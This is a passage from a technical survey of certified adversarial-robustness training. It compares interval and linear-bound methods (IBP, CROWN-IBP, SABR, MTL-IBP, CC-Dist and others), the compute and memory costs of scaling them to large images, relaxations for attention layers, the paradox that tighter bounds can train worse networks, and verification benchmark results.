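| Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

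A few other networks do slightly better on single benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list a CNN-7 with 66.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and a wider CNN-7 with 28.35% on Tiny-ImageNet. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet reaches 40.39%. Its architecture guarantees that the outputs never change by more than the input does, so it doesn't depend on a ReLU relaxation.

Only part of the gain since 2020 comes from new training losses, because the verifier and the training settings also matter. Xu and colleagues certified their networks with interval bounds, while De Palma gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds per image. With plain IBP training, a CNN-7 on Tiny-ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 12.0% in 2020 and has 19.8% in the later benchmark that Melis and colleagues quote.

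Linear bounds are still used, but mainly after training. De Palma uses auto_LiRPA to compute interval bounds during training, then verifies the finished network with linear bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. In assessing the state of the art, they name all of these except CROWN-IBP, the only one with a backward bound pass.

The largest images in these training results are 64 × 64, with either linear or interval bounds, while ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 × 224 images. Someone may have trained with these bounds at that size elsewhere, but the papers on the leading methods of 2026 report no such result. More hardware would overcome some of the obstacles, but others would remain even with unlimited memory.

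### The time and memory of each training step

Fused CROWN-IBP takes roughly three to five times as long as ordinary training and, with the same batch size, needs two to four times as much memory. These factors change little with image size, but they multiply the time and memory that ordinary training needs, which are much higher on large images.

Xu and colleagues found that the fused method needed 39.1 GB for WideResNet with a batch of 100 Tiny-ImageNet crops of 56 × 56 pixels, or 0.39 GB per image. A 224 × 224 image has 16 times as many pixels, so the same layers would need very roughly 6.3 GB per image. Each of the 11 GB GPUs in that experiment could hold one such image, and an 80 GB GPU could hold 12.

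Time grows by the same factor per image, and full ImageNet has about 12.8 times as many training images as Tiny-ImageNet. One epoch would take about 36 hours on the same four GPUs, compared with 7.6 hours for ordinary training, and 100 epochs would take five months. Networks designed for large images shrink the grid early, which would lower both figures, and current GPUs are much faster than these.

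A training program can work around small batches by adding up the gradients of several batches before updating the weights. This takes no extra multiplications, although batch normalisation then computes its averages over fewer images at a time. The program can also split the images across several GPUs. The weight sharding that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested would help less, because a convolutional network's weights take up little memory compared with the values stored for each image.

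This obstacle is therefore purely computational, though it already affects methods that need only intervals. De Palma tested CC-Dist on 64 × 64 ImageNet but left out the versions based on SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R because the experiments would have taken too much computation.

### Interval bounds in deeper networks

Loss fusion computes the hidden-layer bounds with interval propagation, and these bounds become looser with each layer. The main results for CC-Dist and AD-CERT both come from a network of only seven layers. Certified training can still work on deeper networks, since the WideResNet trained by Xu and colleagues had a lower verified error on Tiny-ImageNet than their CNN-7. But the WideResNet also had to learn weights that keep its intervals narrow, which limits what else it can learn.

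Newer methods reduce this pressure by no longer insisting that the training loss be an upper bound on the worst loss. SABR and MTL-IBP, introduced earlier, both combine intervals with attacks. TAPS splits the network in two, trains the first part with intervals and the second with attacks, and so lets the attack's underestimate offset some of the intervals' overestimate. On Tiny-ImageNet, Melis and colleagues list these certified accuracies:

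| Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| TAPS, or its variant with a smaller box | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |

Methods that average an interval loss with another loss can give the interval loss a very small weight. In a test of AD-CERT on Tiny-ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied this weight between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering it raised standard accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply. A small weight can still have a large effect because loose intervals make the interval loss large. Without any interval loss, the network would be almost impossible to certify.

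Tighter hidden-layer bounds would directly reduce the looseness, but computing them would again take the memory and time of full CROWN. At 224 × 224, a single matrix from a typical first layer to the input takes 483 GB when stored in full. Storing only the window of inputs that each neuron depends on, and skipping stable neurons, would greatly reduce this in early layers. During training, however, the number of unstable neurons changes with the weights and ε, so the program needs enough memory for the batch with the most unstable neurons.

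More hardware could in principle overcome this obstacle too, but full CROWN takes 16 times as long when the image side doubles.

### Attention and products of variables

Convolutions need no relaxation, but the attention layers of a Transformer do, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For every pair of positions, the layer computes a score as a sum of products. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and multiplies those weights by further values. Each of these steps needs its own relaxation.

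Suppose that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Since x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The product of u_x − x and y − l_y gives an upper bound in the same way:

xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

The largest gap between xy and either plane is (u_x − l_x)(u_y − l_y), the product of the two interval widths. Doubling the width of every hidden interval quadruples this gap but only doubles the largest gap of a relaxed ReLU. Loose intervals therefore do more harm in a Transformer than in a convolutional network.

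Interval propagation also drops the constraint that the attention weights add up to 1. An image Transformer with 197 positions gives each position a weight of 1/197, or 0.005, if all the scores are equal. If each score can vary by 1 in either direction, a single weight can reach 0.036. Interval propagation lets all 197 weights reach this value at once, for a total of 7.2. If the values they multiply lie between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1, but its interval extends to 7.2.

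Attention also rules out the short windows of convolutional layers, but this doesn't affect a single fused row, which covers the whole layer anyway.

Training with linear bounds works on small Transformers. Xu and colleagues also trained their sentiment classifiers to withstand up to six word replacements. Averaged over five runs, the Transformer reached a verified accuracy of 77.4% with one backward pass and 76.6% with intervals alone. The LSTM reached 76.6% and 76.2%, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Ordinary training gave the Transformer a standard accuracy of 82.0%, so certification did not reduce accuracy by much.

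Image Transformers are a harder case. The alpha-beta-CROWN team trained two unusually small ones on CIFAR-10 for the verification competition, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends. One network divides its image into 4 patches and the other into 16, while a standard Transformer for 224 × 224 images uses 196.

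Both models were trained mainly on adversarial images. One also used an interval loss with a weight of 0.01, but neither used linear bounds in training. Their standard accuracies are 59.78% and 62.21%, far below those of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. More memory would allow larger Transformers, but looser relaxations would still limit how many of their predictions a verifier could certify.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

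Even if tight bounds took no time to compute, training on them might produce a worse network. Zhang and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2019 by comparing CROWN-IBP with the convex adversarial polytope, which uses linear relaxations in every layer. They trained a small four-layer MNIST network with each method while raising ε from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer.

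With the polytope method, the weights did not grow, and at about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink slightly and the verified error started to rise. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error did not rise much. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that training with linear relaxations over-regularises the network, keeping the weights too small to separate the classes well.

A plausible explanation for this is that smaller weights reduce the worst-case term of a linear bound, which is ε times a sum of absolute coefficients. But interval bounds also favor small weights, so this doesn't explain why interval bounds do less damage. One small network is also limited evidence, and the polytope method relied on random projections in this comparison.

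Later work looked at how the bound changes with the weights. Melis and colleagues report that Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to tighter relaxations being discontinuous and creating a harder optimisation problem. De Palma likewise says that the loosest relaxations did best because they are relatively smooth and continuous.

The two-input example shows how such a discontinuity arises. Add a small constant δ to both hidden neurons:

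y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + δ

y₂ = x₁ − x₂ + δ

Both now range from −2 + δ to 2 + δ. The usual rule gives the lower line of a ReLU slope 0 if δ is negative and slope 1 if it is positive. Suppose that z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) is the margin of a two-class classifier:

| δ | Interval lower bound on z | Linear lower bound on z | Loss from the linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Just above 0 | 0 | −2 | 2.13 |

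An arbitrarily small change in δ triples the loss. The gradient does not reflect this jump, because the linear bound is constant at 0 for small negative δ. For positive δ, the bound is −2 + 2δ, so a gradient step increases δ to improve it, even though a small decrease past zero would have removed the whole loss of tightness.

Fixing the lower slope at 0 avoids this jump, but linear bounds are still harder to optimise than intervals. As long as no weight or limit changes sign, an interval bound is a linear function of the weights in any one layer. A linear bound also contains the upper slopes u/(u − l), whose numerators and denominators both depend on the weights of earlier layers. Small changes in early weights can therefore affect the loss in a complicated way. Jovanović and colleagues list this sensitivity as one cause of the paradox.

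Interval training also has an advantage that doesn't depend on the optimiser. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues showing that IBP-based training makes a network's interval bounds tighter relative to the best possible intervals, while other training methods do not. Training on tight linear bounds does less to make a network easy to bound, because the bounds used in the loss already capture some of the relations between neurons.

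*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* addresses the optimisation problem by adding random Gaussian noise to the weights and minimising the average loss over that noise. One version estimates the gradient from loss values alone, so it can be used with bounds that have no useful gradient. A faster version averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the weights.

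In the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to δ turns the jump into a steep but continuous slope. At δ = 0, the average bound is about −0.92 and improves at a rate of about 7 per unit as δ decreases, so a gradient step now goes in the right direction.

The paper reports that, with smoothing, tight relaxations outperform earlier training methods on the same architecture in many settings. This is evidence that optimisation, rather than the tight bounds themselves, causes at least part of the paradox. De Palma also cites work showing that tighter relaxations can certify a wider range of functions, so a better optimiser might also give more accurate networks.

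Even if smoothing solves the problem in general, it needs several bound computations for every training step. With ten noisy copies of the weights, a step takes about ten times as long, on top of the time that tight hidden-layer bounds already need.

Linear bounds can still help training despite the paradox. Fused CROWN-IBP, which ends training with interval bounds, did better than IBP on all the networks in the first table, though not in the shorter runs described earlier.

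### Verifying large inputs after training

Verifying a finished network avoids several of these obstacles, including the memory that training needs for gradients. Ladner and colleagues list these benchmarks with large images or image Transformers in the 2026 competition:

| Benchmark | Input values | Parameters | Instances | Total time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 on ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 6.0 hours |
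| Residual network on Tiny-ImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| Two image Transformers on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 5.6 hours |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 6.0 hours |

Image size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how much of the image is perturbed. The VGGNet16 properties perturb anything from one pixel to the whole image. Perturbing every value makes all 3.2 million neurons in the first layer vary, while perturbing one pixel affects only a 3 × 3 patch, or 576 neurons, and the verifier can treat the rest as constants.

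Nine of the 13 tools listed in the competition entered the VGGNet16 benchmark, and eight entered the one with image Transformers, but a tool could enter a benchmark without solving its instances. The organisers of the Transformer benchmark deliberately made it difficult by removing images that an attack could cause the network to misclassify and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. In each remaining instance, all 3,072 input values may change by 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds.

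These time limits are far too long for training. They average 20 minutes across the 18 VGGNet16 instances. At 20 minutes per image, a single machine would take about 49 years to make one pass over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images.

For networks that had certified training, verification usually reaches an answer at moderate image sizes. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 2.36% of 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images for the CNN-7 and on 4.01% for the wider version.

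Networks trained only on attacked images fare much worse. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images for both the teachers and the networks that learned from them:

| Dataset | ε | Teacher, certified | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

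The ImageNet teacher classified 40.3% of the full test set correctly, compared with 28.2% for the CC-Dist network. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy considerably, but a strong verifier can't replace it on these images.

Verification time is also becoming a limit on certified training research. Across six networks and 60,000 test images, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 images, after almost 35 days of computation on them. The problem was worst for the wider CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where 14.33% of the images remained undecided. The network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere between its certified accuracy of 60.28% and 74.61%.
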